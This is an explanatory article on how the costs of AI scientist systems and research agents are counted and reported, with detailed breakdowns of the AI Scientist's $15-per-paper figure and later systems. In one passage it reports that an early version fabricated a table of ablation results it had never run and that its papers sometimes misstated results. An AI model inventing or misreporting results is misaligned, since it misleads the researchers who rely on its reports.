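# What automated research projects cost: the figures reported for AI scientist systems and research agents

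## How is the cost of an automated research project counted?

An AI scientist system is software in which language models propose a research idea, run the experiments and write up the result with little or no human help. Language models are programs that generate text and code, and such a system may call one hundreds of times in a single project. Since 2024 developers have often published a cost alongside their results. The best-known figure is about $15 per paper, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, gave for a system working on small machine-learning problems. Other developers report dollars per idea, per attempt or per campaign. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, put the bill for four AI agents that spent 104 hours training a language model at about $12,000. (An agent is a language model working in a loop: it chooses an action, such as running a command,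 receives the result and chooses again.)

The reported costs measure different things. Comparing them requires knowing which resources the developers counted, what prices they used, and what they divided the total by.

### The stages of a project

The system of Lu and colleagues follows the usual order of work. First, the model drafts ideas, gives each one an experimental plan and scores, revises them over several rounds, and searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, to discard those too close to published work. This stage uses tokens, the units of text (roughly a short word or part of one) in which providers measure and bill model use, and needs almost no other computing.

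Next a coding assistant plans a list of experiments, edits the code and runs it. If the code crashes or takes too long, the assistant receives the error and can retry up to four times. After each experiment it takes notes and replans, for up to five rounds. This stage uses GPU-hours (one graphics processor used for one hour) as well as tokens. A bug can waste tokens on the faulty code and its repair, and processor time on whatever ran before the crash.

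During analysis and writing, tokens are again the only cost. The assistant edits a plotting script, fills in a conference template section by section, searches for references and corrects formatting errors. An automated reviewer then scores the paper. Lu and colleagues found that each review cost $0.25 to $0.50.

Human time is needed mainly at the start, to supply working starter code for each topic, and at the end, to check the papers, whose scientific content Lu and colleagues advised readers not to take at face value. Longer projects also need people while they run. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project that took one to two hours of human oversight a day during its active phases, in addition to the recorded interventions.

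Which stage costs most depends on the research. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) describes a system that maps the literature to find gaps. By its estimates, model calls cost $5 to $10 for the mapping, $2 to $4 for development, and $1 to $2 for evaluation, writing and review combined. The system in *AppliedScientist* (2026) revises existing papers over five rounds of automated review for about $65 per paper, most of which goes to model calls during execution and experiments rather than to the reviews. In computational materials science, simulation can cost far more than model calls. The project in *MatHarness* (2026) used about 970 GPU-hours of quantum-mechanical simulation and at most a few tens of dollars' worth of model calls.

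### How providers bill tokens

Providers set prices per million tokens, and the price depends on how the model handles the token. The table gives list prices (published prices before any discount or subscription) for two current models, taken from Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's *Pricing* developer pages. Users can pay quite different amounts.

| Kind of token | What it covers | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
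|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | New text that the provider does not store | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| Cache write | New text that the provider stores for reuse | $5.00 (five minutes) or $8.00 (one hour) | $12.50 |
| Cached input (cache read) | Text from an earlier request, reused | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Output | Text the model generates, reasoning included | $20.00 | $50.00 |

Input is everything the system sends to the model, including instructions, files, earlier messages and the results of commands. Output is everything the model generates, including reasoning tokens, the working text that comes before the answer and that the customer may never see. In a sample record in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens. If a response reaches its length limit before any visible answer appears, the customer still pays for it.

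Caching applies only to input. When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse the processing it has already done. The customer pays a premium to store the text, then a small fraction of the input price each time it is reused. The match must start at the beginning of the request, so if an early line changes, everything after it is processed as new text.

### Why rereading makes up so much of the bill

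A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next. The harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, therefore has to send the whole history of the session every time. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, write the cost of one call as

cost of a call = (cache reads × read price) + (cache writes × write price) + (uncached input × input price) + (output × output price)

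and the cost of a session is the sum over its calls.

Suppose an agent on Claude Opus 5.5 starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and makes 200 calls. Each call adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 300 of them generated by the model and the rest returned by its tools. The model generates 60,000 tokens in total, and the harness writes 209,000 tokens to the cache. Cache reads come to 21.7 million tokens, because the earlier history is read again on every call. At list price, the reads cost $4.34, the writes $1.04 and the output $1.20, for a total of $6.58. Without caching, the same session would cost about $89. Doubling the number of calls to 400 would more than triple the cost, to about $21, because the later calls have a longer history to read.

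Real sessions look much like this. In two collections of recorded sessions, Park and colleagues found that cache reads made up a larger share of the cost as the history grew, rising from 13% to 53% in one collection and from 30% to 73% in the other. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 programming tasks and also found that input, not output, drove the cost, even with caching. One session in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a paper on agents for self-driving laboratories, used 557 model calls, 56.1 million input tokens and 210,000 output tokens. The input cost $47 and would have cost $281 without caching.

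Cache reads are not always the largest item, though. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) breaks down one brain-imaging analysis that cost about $140, of which $75 went on cache writes, $54 on cache reads and $13 on output. Waiting may be part of the reason. Anthropic's cache lapses after five minutes without use unless the customer pays a higher price to keep it for an hour. An agent that waits longer than that for a training job or a person's reply has to write its whole history to the cache again. With a history of 200,000 tokens on Opus 5.5, the next call's input then costs $1.00 instead of the $0.04 it would cost as a cache read. Research agents wait a great deal. In the ten-week project above, queues and training took up roughly 90% of the time.

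A token total alone is a poor guide to cost. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on questions about scanned financial records. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used about 13.8 million tokens per attempt and cost $0.25, while Grok 4.7 used about 3.9 million and cost $3.55. DeepSeek cost less because nearly all of its tokens were very cheap cache reads.

### The cost ledger

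A complete account of a project has four lines:

full cost = (tokens × prices) + (GPU-hours × hourly rate) + (human hours × wage) + (a share of development and failed runs)

The token line can sometimes be taken directly from logs, but logs have gaps. For some models, *NatureBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on published scientific problems, estimates output from the length of the text, at about four English characters per token. *MatHarness* has no central token record and gives only an upper bound, calculated from the price of single calls. Fees for outside tools also belong on this line and are easy to forget. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches on top of the tokens, and the costs that Tambi and colleagues report leave out the charges for the document-reading service their agents used.

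Calculating the cost of GPU time requires choosing an hourly rate and deciding which hours to count. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) assumes a rate of $2.00 an hour for an A100 processor, close to the median rental price in 2026, and for most of the campaign counts only the hours when jobs were running. *AIProver* (2026), on software that turns mathematical research into computer-checkable proofs, uses Amazon's on-demand list price of $6.88 an hour for the newer H100. It counts all 144 GPU-hours reserved for each system that ran a model locally, including idle time. Both methods are defensible, but they would give different totals for the same work.

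Calculating the cost of human labor requires a wage and a record of hours worked, but many projects have no such record. Development costs cover what the developers spent before the reported run on building the system, writing templates and evaluations, and runs they abandoned.

The marginal cost of an automated research project is the cost of one more run once the system, its code templates and its evaluations exist. Full cost adds a share of development, failed runs, hardware and human work. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas, reports a cost of $0.185 per saved idea for its method on the model GPT-5.4. That figure excludes the cost of building the graph the method searches and only partly accounts for failed or unsaved attempts. It is about right for someone who already has the graph and wants another idea, but it isn't comparable to a researcher's salary,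 which also pays for training and unsuccessful work.

### What the total is divided by

The simplest unit is a run, which is one execution from the starting instructions to the stop. Counting runs takes no judgement because a run counts whether or not it produces anything usable. The average cost in *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, was $12.21 over the 396 runs that started. An average over many runs is far more informative than the cost of a single run, because Bai and colleagues found that runs on the same task could differ up to thirtyfold in tokens, though the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

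The cost per idea is low because a system may generate fifty ideas in one run, many of which never become papers. A completed paper only has to be a finished document, while an accepted paper must also satisfy reviewers, so there are fewer accepted papers and each costs more. Some developers divide the total cost by the number of experiments or agent-hours. An agent-hour is one agent working for one hour of clock time, including time spent waiting. Both units measure activity, whether or not the agents learn anything. The unit closest to the purpose of research is the verified finding, a result that someone has checked independently. It is also the hardest to use, because people have to agree on what counts as a finding and then pay for the check.

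The *Athanor* campaign shows how much these unit costs can differ. Its four agents worked 416 agent-hours and launched 500 jobs, so the $12,000 comes to about $29 per agent-hour or $24 per job. The team submitted one model, so the cost per finished model was $12,000.

Counting cost per solved question instead of per attempt can reverse a ranking. In the tests by Tambi and colleagues, GLM 5.3 Flash was the cheapest agent per attempt, at $0.24 against $0.25 for DeepSeek. But DeepSeek solved more of the questions, so it cost less per solved question, at about $0.68 against about $0.87 for GLM.

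### An invented example

In a hypothetical project, a system starts work on 20 ideas and completes 10 papers, of which human reviewers accept two.

| Ledger line | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | List price, all 20 ideas | $200 |
| GPU time | 100 GPU-hours at $3 | $300 |
| Human work | 10 hours at $50 | $500 |
| Earlier failed runs | Two abandoned attempts | $200 |
| Share of development | $40,000 spread over 50 projects | $800 |
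| Full cost | | $2,000 |

The developers can report $20 per paper if they count only tokens and divide by completed papers. If they also count GPU time, the figure is $50. If they divide the full cost by accepted papers, it is $1,000. All three are correct "costs per paper" for the same project. The largest is fifty times the smallest because counting the full cost instead of only tokens raises the figure tenfold, and dividing by accepted instead of completed papers raises it another fivefold.

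The marginal cost in this example is $500, made up of $200 for tokens and $300 for GPU time. This already includes the ten ideas that never became papers, but the two abandoned runs need a separate line. Of the ten human hours, the time spent reading the finished papers could fairly count as marginal because it recurs with every run, while the time spent setting up the topic may not.

The $800 is the least certain number in the table because it depends on the developers using the system for 50 projects. If they stop after five, each project's share of the development cost is $8,000, and an accepted paper costs $4,600.

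## What did the first figure of $15 per paper cover?

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, released the AI Scientist in August 2024 with academics from Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The reported cost per paper varied slightly. Lu and colleagues wrote "less than $15 per paper" in their abstract, about $15 in their introduction and around $10 to $15 in their results. Sakana AI gave approximately $15 in its announcement. On the project's code page, Lu and colleagues tied the figure to one language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were answering a question about the cost of each idea, which differs from the cost of each paper because nearly half of Sonnet's ideas never became papers.

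### The twelve runs

Lu and colleagues tried the system with four language models on three topics, twelve runs in all. The first topic was diffusion modeling, in which small networks learn to turn random noise into simple two-dimensional shapes. The second was language modeling, using a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, trained on text such as Shakespeare's works. The third was grokking, the poorly understood way in which some networks suddenly begin to generalize long after they have fitted their training data. For each topic, people supplied a template with code for a small working experiment. The system received one or two example ideas, generated about fifty more, tried to carry them out, and wrote papers on those whose experiments succeeded.

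The table gives the approximate cost of each run and the number of completed papers per topic that Lu and colleagues reported. The last two columns show each model's cost per paper, calculated by dividing the cost of its three runs by the number of papers it completed. The first of these columns includes only model calls, and the second adds GPU rental at an assumed $2.50 an hour.

| Model | Cost per run | Papers (diffusion, language, grokking) | Model calls per paper | With GPU rental |
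|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $250 | 38, 20, 25 | $9.04 | $17.71 |
| GPT-4o | $300 | 16, 16, 13 | $20.00 | $36.00 |
| DeepSeek Coder | $10 | 31, 23, 36 | $0.33 | $8.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $120 | 21, 21, 30 | $5.00 | $15.00 |

The "less than $15" figure holds for Sonnet on every topic if only model calls are counted. Its papers cost $6.58 each on diffusion, $10.00 on grokking and $12.50 on language modeling. Papers by OpenAI's GPT-4o all cost more than $15, at $18.75 each on the cheapest topics and $23.08 on grokking. Lu and colleagues say they calculated their range of $10 to $15 from the total cost and the number of papers, but they don't specify which runs they included. The average cost per paper is $7.03 across all twelve runs and $12.89 across the Sonnet and GPT-4o runs, so the range may describe only those two models.

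GPT-4o was expensive per paper mainly because it failed to finish papers. It cost $5.84 per idea, only a fifth more than Sonnet's $4.87. Its experiments succeeded for 69 of 154 ideas, but it had trouble writing LaTeX, the typesetting language of most machine-learning papers, and completed only 45 papers. If all 69 papers had compiled at no extra cost, each would have cost about $13. Sonnet wrote up all 83 of its successful experiments, and its average cost of $9.04 per paper includes the 71 ideas that led to no paper.

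DeepSeek's figure of 33 cents needs more caution, because some papers counted as "completed" were unfinished. Lu and colleagues found that papers by DeepSeek Coder and Meta's Llama often had missing sections and results. Their automated reviewer gave DeepSeek's papers average scores of 3.1 to 3.3, depending on the topic, compared with 3.4 to 4.1 for Sonnet's. Papers that human reviewers accept at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, average around 6.

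The DeepSeek runs also help show what the reported totals leave out. A $10 total cannot include half a day on eight high-end processors, and it probably doesn't include the automated reviews either. At $0.25 to $0.50 each, reviews of the 36 grokking papers would have cost $9 to $18, about as much as the whole run or more. Adding one review per paper would raise DeepSeek's cost per paper to between $0.58 and $0.83, while Sonnet's would rise by at most $0.50, to $9.54.

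The runs also differed from the system that Lu and colleagues describe. The AI Scientist is designed to add each finished paper and its review to an archive, which it uses to generate the next idea. For these runs, the team instead generated all the ideas in advance, which let it pay for that phase only once and run the experiments in parallel. Lu and colleagues saw no loss in review scores from this, but the published price is for the batch process, not the open-ended loop.

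### The processors

Each run took about 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100s, or 96 GPU-hours, a little under two per idea. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is $240 per run, nearly as much as Sonnet's model calls. This adds $8.67 to the cost of each Sonnet paper and brings the total to $17.71, above the advertised $15. Including GPU time makes DeepSeek's papers 25 times as expensive, so a Sonnet paper costs about twice as much as a DeepSeek paper, rather than 27 times as much.

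This calculation may overstate the hardware cost, though. Lu and colleagues note that the experiments were very small and did not keep the H100s busy, so cheaper processors would probably have taken a similar time. If a processor renting for $0.50 an hour could do the same work in 12 hours, the hardware would add only $1.73 to a Sonnet paper, for a total of $10.77, well below the claimed $15.

The experiments were small partly because the team had limited computing power. The design doesn't require experiments to finish in minutes, but the $15 price depends on their doing so. A research question that needs a larger model would cost more in GPU time even if the language model wrote the same amount of code.

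### Templates, mishaps and quality

The $15 also excludes the work of writing the templates. To study a new topic, a user has to write an experiment script, a plotting script, a description of the task and some example ideas, and adapt the paper template. Even for the three original topics, users must first run the unmodified experiment on their own machine, because running times differ between machines. For language modeling, they must also prepare the data.

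The cost of a run does not include the work of building the system. An early version of the writing instructions told the system to always include ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see which ones matter. When it had not run any, it sometimes invented a whole table of results. The developers found the problem and changed the instructions. They also had to deal with problems in the code the system wrote. In one run, a script kept relaunching itself until a person intervened. In another, the code saved a copy of the model after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

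Lu and colleagues compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it works. They examined one Sonnet paper, on diffusion, in detail. Its main numbers matched the experiment logs, and the method did improve some results. But the paper described a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, although lower values are better on that measure. It also named the wrong processors and cited only nine works. Part of the new network did not do what the paper claimed, and noticing this took some knowledge of the field. The automated reviewer gave the paper a score of 5 and recommended rejection.

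Some of these weaknesses are connected to the low price. Lu and colleagues say they could afford only a few experiments per idea, which made it hard to control for differences in model size or running time and often led to "deceptive or inaccurate conclusions". Running more experiments would have made the papers more reliable, but it would also have increased their cost. Lu and colleagues also recommended checking the code by hand before trusting a result.

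The same data also put an upper limit on the cost of a paper that scored 6, a stricter standard than completion. Only one of the twelve runs, Sonnet's on diffusion, produced any such paper. The three Sonnet runs cost $750 in total, so each paper that scored 6 cost at most $750, or less if there were several. A 6 from this reviewer is weak evidence of quality, because in a test on 500 past conference submissions, the reviewer accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected.

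### Version 2

In April 2025, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) introduced a second version that doesn't need topic-specific templates. It writes its first experiment from scratch, then searches a tree of variations. At each step it runs several versions of the code in parallel, tries to repair those that crashed and builds on the most promising of the rest. The search runs through four stages, from a basic prototype to ablation studies. The blogger lovkush, in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, points out that the idea stage still takes human-written code as input, though this code is generic and plays a smaller role than the old templates did.

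The published cost rose with version 2. According to SourcePulse's *AI-Scientist-v2 by SakanaAI*, a summary of the code repository, the experiments cost around $15 to $20 per run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The blogger hoangyell, in *AI Scientist-v2*, gives the same range and adds a few dollars for generating ideas and about $5 for writing the paper with OpenAI's o1. Without idea generation, the total is about $20 to $25, more than twice the cost of model calls for a completed Sonnet paper in version 1.

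The two prices also cover different units. Version 1's is an average per completed paper, including the cost of ideas that failed, while version 2's is for a single run, which may produce no paper. SourcePulse notes that version 2 succeeds less often than version 1, especially without a strong starting template. If half the runs failed at the experiment stage, each completed paper would cost $30 to $40 for experiments and $5 for writing. Despite the higher price, version 2 "doesn't necessarily produce better papers than v1", according to a note from the developers quoted by lovkush.

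Much of the extra cost comes from running more experiments. Version 1 allowed at most five per idea, not counting repairs. For a set of workshop submissions, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, gave version 2 a budget of 57 nodes, each of which was one attempt at an experiment and could run for up to an hour. Each paper took between several hours and the 15-hour limit they had set. Renting one H100 for 15 hours at $2.50 an hour would cost $37.50. If all 57 nodes ran for the full hour, each on its own H100, the bill would be $142.50, several times the cost of the model calls. Larger budgets seem to help, since the team's automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers produced with more nodes when the team varied the number from 4 to 32.

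### Three papers from 161 ideas

The same article appeared in *Nature* in March 2026 as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), with the authors in a different order. In its main experiment, the team submitted three papers written by version 2 to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, with the organizers' consent. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned to do with any that passed.

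The AI Scientist wrote all three papers without human editing, but people decided which ideas, experiments and drafts went forward, and the supplement lists how many of each there were.

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization (passed) | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |
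| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 |

The system produced 37 drafts to get three papers. The team picked one experiment attempt for each paper and had the system write it up several times, so the drafts were not 37 separate studies. The paper that passed was the best of 24 drafts.

People first checked whether each proposal suited the workshop and whether the models could realistically carry it out. They then discarded attempts whose code had errors or did not test the stated hypothesis. They checked the drafts for missing citations, figures that had not loaded, duplicated graphics and excess length. For the pest-detection paper, they also chose real-world datasets and rewrote the instructions to steer the system toward applied topics.

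Lu and colleagues argue that this selection does not make the papers less automated, because without it the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and "at a greater total cost". This is a reasonable defense of the claim about automation, but it also means that the price of a single run is a poor estimate of the price of a paper good enough to submit.

At the repository's prices of $15 to $20 per attempt and $5 per draft, the 30 attempts and 37 drafts behind the three papers would have cost roughly $635 to $785 in model calls, or $212 to $262 per submitted paper. Only one paper passed, so the cost per success was the full $635 to $785, about thirty times the price of one attempt and one draft. The true figure could be lower if some attempts stopped early, but the estimate leaves out processors, idea generation and the hours people spent choosing.

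Giving all 161 ideas as many attempts and drafts as the three selected ones received would have cost far more, roughly $34,000 to $42,000. Some of the other 158 ideas might also have led to acceptable papers, which would have lowered the cost per success. But someone would still have had to find the good papers among nearly two thousand drafts.

The successful paper also met a modest standard. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the team judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference. When Yamada and colleagues checked the successful paper's code, they found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data, a flaw that could undermine the results. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, an abstract for the workshop, the developers describe verifying AI outputs as time-intensive, but the price of a run does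 not include that time.

The 2026 supplement also repeats the 2024 experiments' cost per run and average of $10 to $15 per paper, but lists slightly fewer papers. Sonnet's total falls from 83 to 81, which raises its cost to $9.26 per paper, and GPT-4o's falls from 45 to 43, which raises its cost to $20.93. The scores are also lower after a switch to a newer automated reviewer. Sonnet's diffusion papers now average 2.97 instead of 3.82, and no paper from any of the twelve runs scores above 5. By the newer reviewer's scores, the system spent $2,040 on model calls without producing a paper that scored 6, whereas by the 2024 reviewer's scores such a paper had cost at most $750.

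### How the figure spread

News reports in 2024 repeated the price but left out most of the conditions it depended on. The Decoder put $15 in its headline and wrote that the system had produced a complete paper in each research area for less than that. This was true when the system used Sonnet but not when it used GPT-4o, which Lu and colleagues had tested on the same topics. Eliaçık (2024), in *Sakana’s The AI Scientist makes academic papers easier and surprisingly cheaper*, gave the cost as around $15 and connected it with "high-quality" research, although Lu and colleagues had called the papers "medium-quality".

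Their wording was close to the developers' own. In its announcement, Sakana AI had given the figure without naming a model or hardware, and had presented the cost as a sign that the system could "democratize research". Only the tables in the full paper showed that the cost per paper ranged from 33 cents to $20 depending on the model.

A catalogue entry by VIPS, dated April 2026, still lists a cost of about $15 per paper in the same short table as the accepted workshop paper of 2025. But the $15 figure comes from version 1, which never submitted anything to a workshop. Version 2 produced the accepted paper, after eight experiment attempts and 24 drafts.

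## What have later AI scientist systems reported?

Developers' figures from 2025 and 2026 range from about $10 for a small project to more than $10,000 for four days of model training. The largest project was a mathematical proof by about ten thousand agents. OpenAI gave no dollar figure for it, but an outside estimate is several million dollars. The figures vary partly because the projects differ and partly because people calculated them in different ways.

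Few of the figures are direct records of spending. The closest is *AppliedScientist*'s figure of about $65 to revise a paper. The figures from Zhou and colleagues and from *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* are logged GPU-hours multiplied by a rental rate. In *meta-pipe*, Lin and Yeh (2026) used token prices to project what their software would cost to run. In *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) announced the price customers would pay. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) paid flat subscription fees and estimated what the same usage would have cost at per-token prices.

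Other figures are not in dollars. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), whose agents re-analyze published finance papers, reports its work in agents, hours and tokens. *AIM* (2026), which describes software that manages research ideas for agents, reports tokens per run. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, give GPU limits for Sakana AI's third system but no cost per paper in their main text. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, gives the cost of the agents' peer reviews but not of their research.

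The table sets these figures side by side. A dash marks a quantity without a confirmed figure.

| System and date | Model | Output | Dollars | Tokens | GPU-hours | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2, April 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | One run | $20–25 | – | – | Secondhand estimate | hoangyell |
| Kosmos, November 2025 | – | One run, with three or four reports | $200 | Tens of millions | – | Price charged to customers | Rodriques and Hinks |
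| meta-pipe, 2026 | Claude Opus 4, Haiku 3.5 | One meta-analysis of 5–10 studies | $15–30 | – | – | Projection | Lin and Yeh |
| AI-Supervisor, 2026 | – | One project | $8–16 | – | – | Estimate | *AI-Supervisor* |
| AppliedScientist, 2026 | – | One revised paper | $65 | – | 9 | Spending, rounded | *AppliedScientist* |
| Zeta-function proof, August 2026 | Unreleased Claude model | One proof | – | 31 million written | – | Token count | Gusev and Bernal Neira |
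| Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | One proof | Several million to about $10 million | 130 billion output | – | Official figure missing; outside estimate | Gusev and Bernal Neira |
| Theory swarms, September 2026 | Mainly GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 potential papers, 8 proposals | $800 a month, or over $15,000 at metered rates | – | – | Subscription fees; estimate from session logs | Gusev and Bernal Neira |
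| AIM, September 2026 | – | One run on one task | – | 19–370 million input | – | Token count | *AIM* |
| The Agentic Scientist, October 2026 | 14 pairings of model and harness | One paper | – | – | Up to 240 | Dollars missing; GPU limit | Lange and colleagues |
| Athanor, October 2026 | – | One trained model | $11,800 | – | 3,086 | Estimate from logs | Zhou and colleagues |
| Virtual-cell campaign, November 2026 | Claude, DeepSeek and Codex | One month-long campaign | $4,040 for GPUs | – | 2,020 | Estimate from logs | *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* |
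| Finance re-analysis, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | One re-analyzed paper | – | 126 million | – | Token count | *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* |
| 936-agent society, November 2026 | Mostly Claude | 936 studies | $52.65, for reviews only | – | – | Partial bill | Maier |

### Money spent and money projected

AppliedScientist's five rounds of revision take about nine hours on one high-memory GPU. In each round, the system edits the code, runs new experiments and rewrites the manuscript, and a separate automated reviewer scores the new version. Humans had already supplied the original paper's idea, method, working code and first experiments, so the $65 pays for a smaller part of a research project than the $15 did in 2024.

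The *AppliedScientist* team revised 30 ICLR submissions, 25 rejected and 5 borderline acceptances, for about $2,000 and 270 GPU-hours. The team limited the study to this size because 100 papers would have taken an estimated $6,500 and 900 GPU-hours, which was more than it had. To keep hardware costs down, it also chose only papers whose experiments could run on one GPU or none.

The $2,000 probably doesn't cover the whole study. One run over 30 papers at $65 each would cost about that much, but the team compared three ways of guiding the revisions. One started with the conference's own reviews, another used automated reviews throughout, and the third gave the system the same instruction to criticize itself in every round. If all three were run on all 30 papers, the total would have been closer to $6,000.

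The cost per successful paper depends on which version of each paper is counted. The team reported each paper's best revision, and all 30 scored at least 6 out of 10 with the automated reviewer. Only 12 had reached that score before revision, so each additional paper cost about $110. But scores sometimes fell from one round to the next. One paper on time series started at 7 and then scored 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7.

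The team lists every score for ten of the papers. Four of the ten originals scored at least 6, as did the best versions of all ten and the last versions of seven. Counting the last version instead of the best doubles the cost of each additional paper scoring at least 6, from about $108 to about $217. A user could avoid this by keeping the highest-scoring version, but some of the high scores may be luck, since the reviewer scores each version independently. A second automated reviewer that wasn't used to guide the revisions also scored the best versions higher than the originals, but by an average of 0.65 points, compared with 1.16 from the first reviewer.

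The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or thin evidence, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, so more money would not have fixed every paper. The cost was about $15 per resolved weakness.

Lin and Yeh put the cost of meta-pipe at $15 to $30. The software carries out a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several medical studies into one estimate. It searches for studies, screens them, extracts their data, runs the statistics and drafts the manuscript. Lin and Yeh projected the cost of each stage from Anthropic's token prices and did not measure it on real reviews, so their figure is weaker evidence than a measured cost.

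| Stage | Projected API cost |
|---|---|
| Screening studies | $2–5 |
| Extracting data | $8–18 |
| Assessing risk of bias | $2–4 |
| Writing the manuscript | $1–3 |
| Sum of the stages | $13–30 |

Extraction costs the most because the model has to read each study in full. The statistics run in ordinary software and use hardly any tokens.

A projection like this depends on guesses about how much the model will read and write, and it can easily leave out reruns, long reasoning and the rereading of earlier text. Lin and Yeh plan to log tokens at each stage in a later validation study. They don't yet know how the cost grows for reviews of more than 50 studies. They also require a person to make decisions at five points, including which studies are eligible and how far to trust the evidence, but they don't give a cost for that person's time.

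Lin and Yeh also have not measured how often the finished review is correct. They calculate that if each of the ten stages were 95% accurate and errors were independent, only 60% of reviews would have no errors. At that rate, a correct review would cost $25 to $50. They consider the 60% much too pessimistic, because people correct some errors along the way and the statistical stages don't add language model errors. The cost per correct review is unknown until the validation study is done.

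### What Kosmos customers pay

Kosmos belongs to Edison Scientific, a commercial spinout of the research organization FutureHouse. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad question, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours. It sends out agents to analyze the data or search the literature, and collects their findings in a shared record. At the end, it writes three or four reports. The system's technical report, *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), gives an average of 166 data-analysis rollouts and 36 literature rollouts per run, where a rollout is one agent working through one assigned task. Together, the agents run 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers.

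At launch, Rodriques and Hinks set the price at 200 credits, or $200, per run. Edison Scientific's own cost per run could be higher, if it was subsidizing early users, or lower, if the price also covered development and profit. Rodriques and Hinks called the price "heavily discounted" and expected it to rise, but even the discounted price could have covered the cost of a run.

The price works out to about a dollar per rollout. Edison Scientific also lists its separate data-analysis agent at one credit, so the price of a Kosmos run may depend on the number of tasks, regardless of how many tokens and how much computing each one uses.

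Different customers also paid different amounts for the same run. Edison Scientific's *Get Edison* offered founding subscribers 650 credits a month for $200, enough for three runs at about $67 each, with 50 credits left over. The credits expired, so a subscriber who needed only one run in a month still paid $200 for it. Academics received 650 credits a month free. Edison Scientific's *Building AI Native Biopharma* later announced the end of founding subscriptions and a single grant of 2,000 credits, enough for ten runs, in place of the academics' monthly credits.

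The $200 figure is also for an older product. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *How We Built Kosmos* that the original version took one prompt and worked on it alone, while the new one stays available, discusses the approach with the user, takes feedback and can start further agents on machines with GPUs. A "run" is no longer an obvious unit for this work. Edison Scientific still lists the original, now called Kosmos Legacy, at 200 credits.

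One Kosmos run may not be enough to settle a question. Rodriques and Hinks say that Kosmos often "goes down rabbit holes" or pursues statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant results, and that their staff often run it several times on the same objective. Three runs would have cost $600 at the launch price. The reports also need checking. Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to assess 102 statements from three reports, and the scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate. Of the statements that combined data and literature into an interpretation, only 57.9% were accurate.

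The company compared the price with the time scientists would need to do the work. Seven scientists estimated that the findings of a full run would have taken them 6.14 months on average. Mitchener and colleagues also made their own estimate, allowing two hours for each data analysis and 15 minutes for each paper, which comes to about 707 hours, or a little over four months, for an average run. This second estimate covers repeating everything Kosmos did, including dead ends. A scientist who knew the field might reach the same finding without reading 1,500 papers.

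### Reports without a total

Sakana AI's first system became famous for its price, but the main text on its third, The Agentic Scientist, doesn't give a dollar cost for a campaign. Lange and colleagues do write that autonomous campaigns "cheaply screen many directions".

They do state how much hardware the search for ideas could use. Their main comparison tested 14 pairings of model and harness on five research tasks, for 70 campaigns of 20 search rounds each and 70 papers. On the four tasks that needed GPUs, the limit per round ranged from two H100s for an hour to four H100s for three hours. If every round used its full allowance once, the search would take 40 to 240 GPU-hours per paper, or $100 to $600 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. All 70 campaigns together would take about 8,100 GPU-hours, or roughly $20,000.

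These figures are upper limits, and actual use may have been well below them. But they cover only the search. After choosing the best program, the system runs comparisons, ablation studies and further analyses, which also use processors, before it writes the paper. The fifth task ran on ordinary processors for half an hour per round, so its papers probably cost little beyond the model calls.

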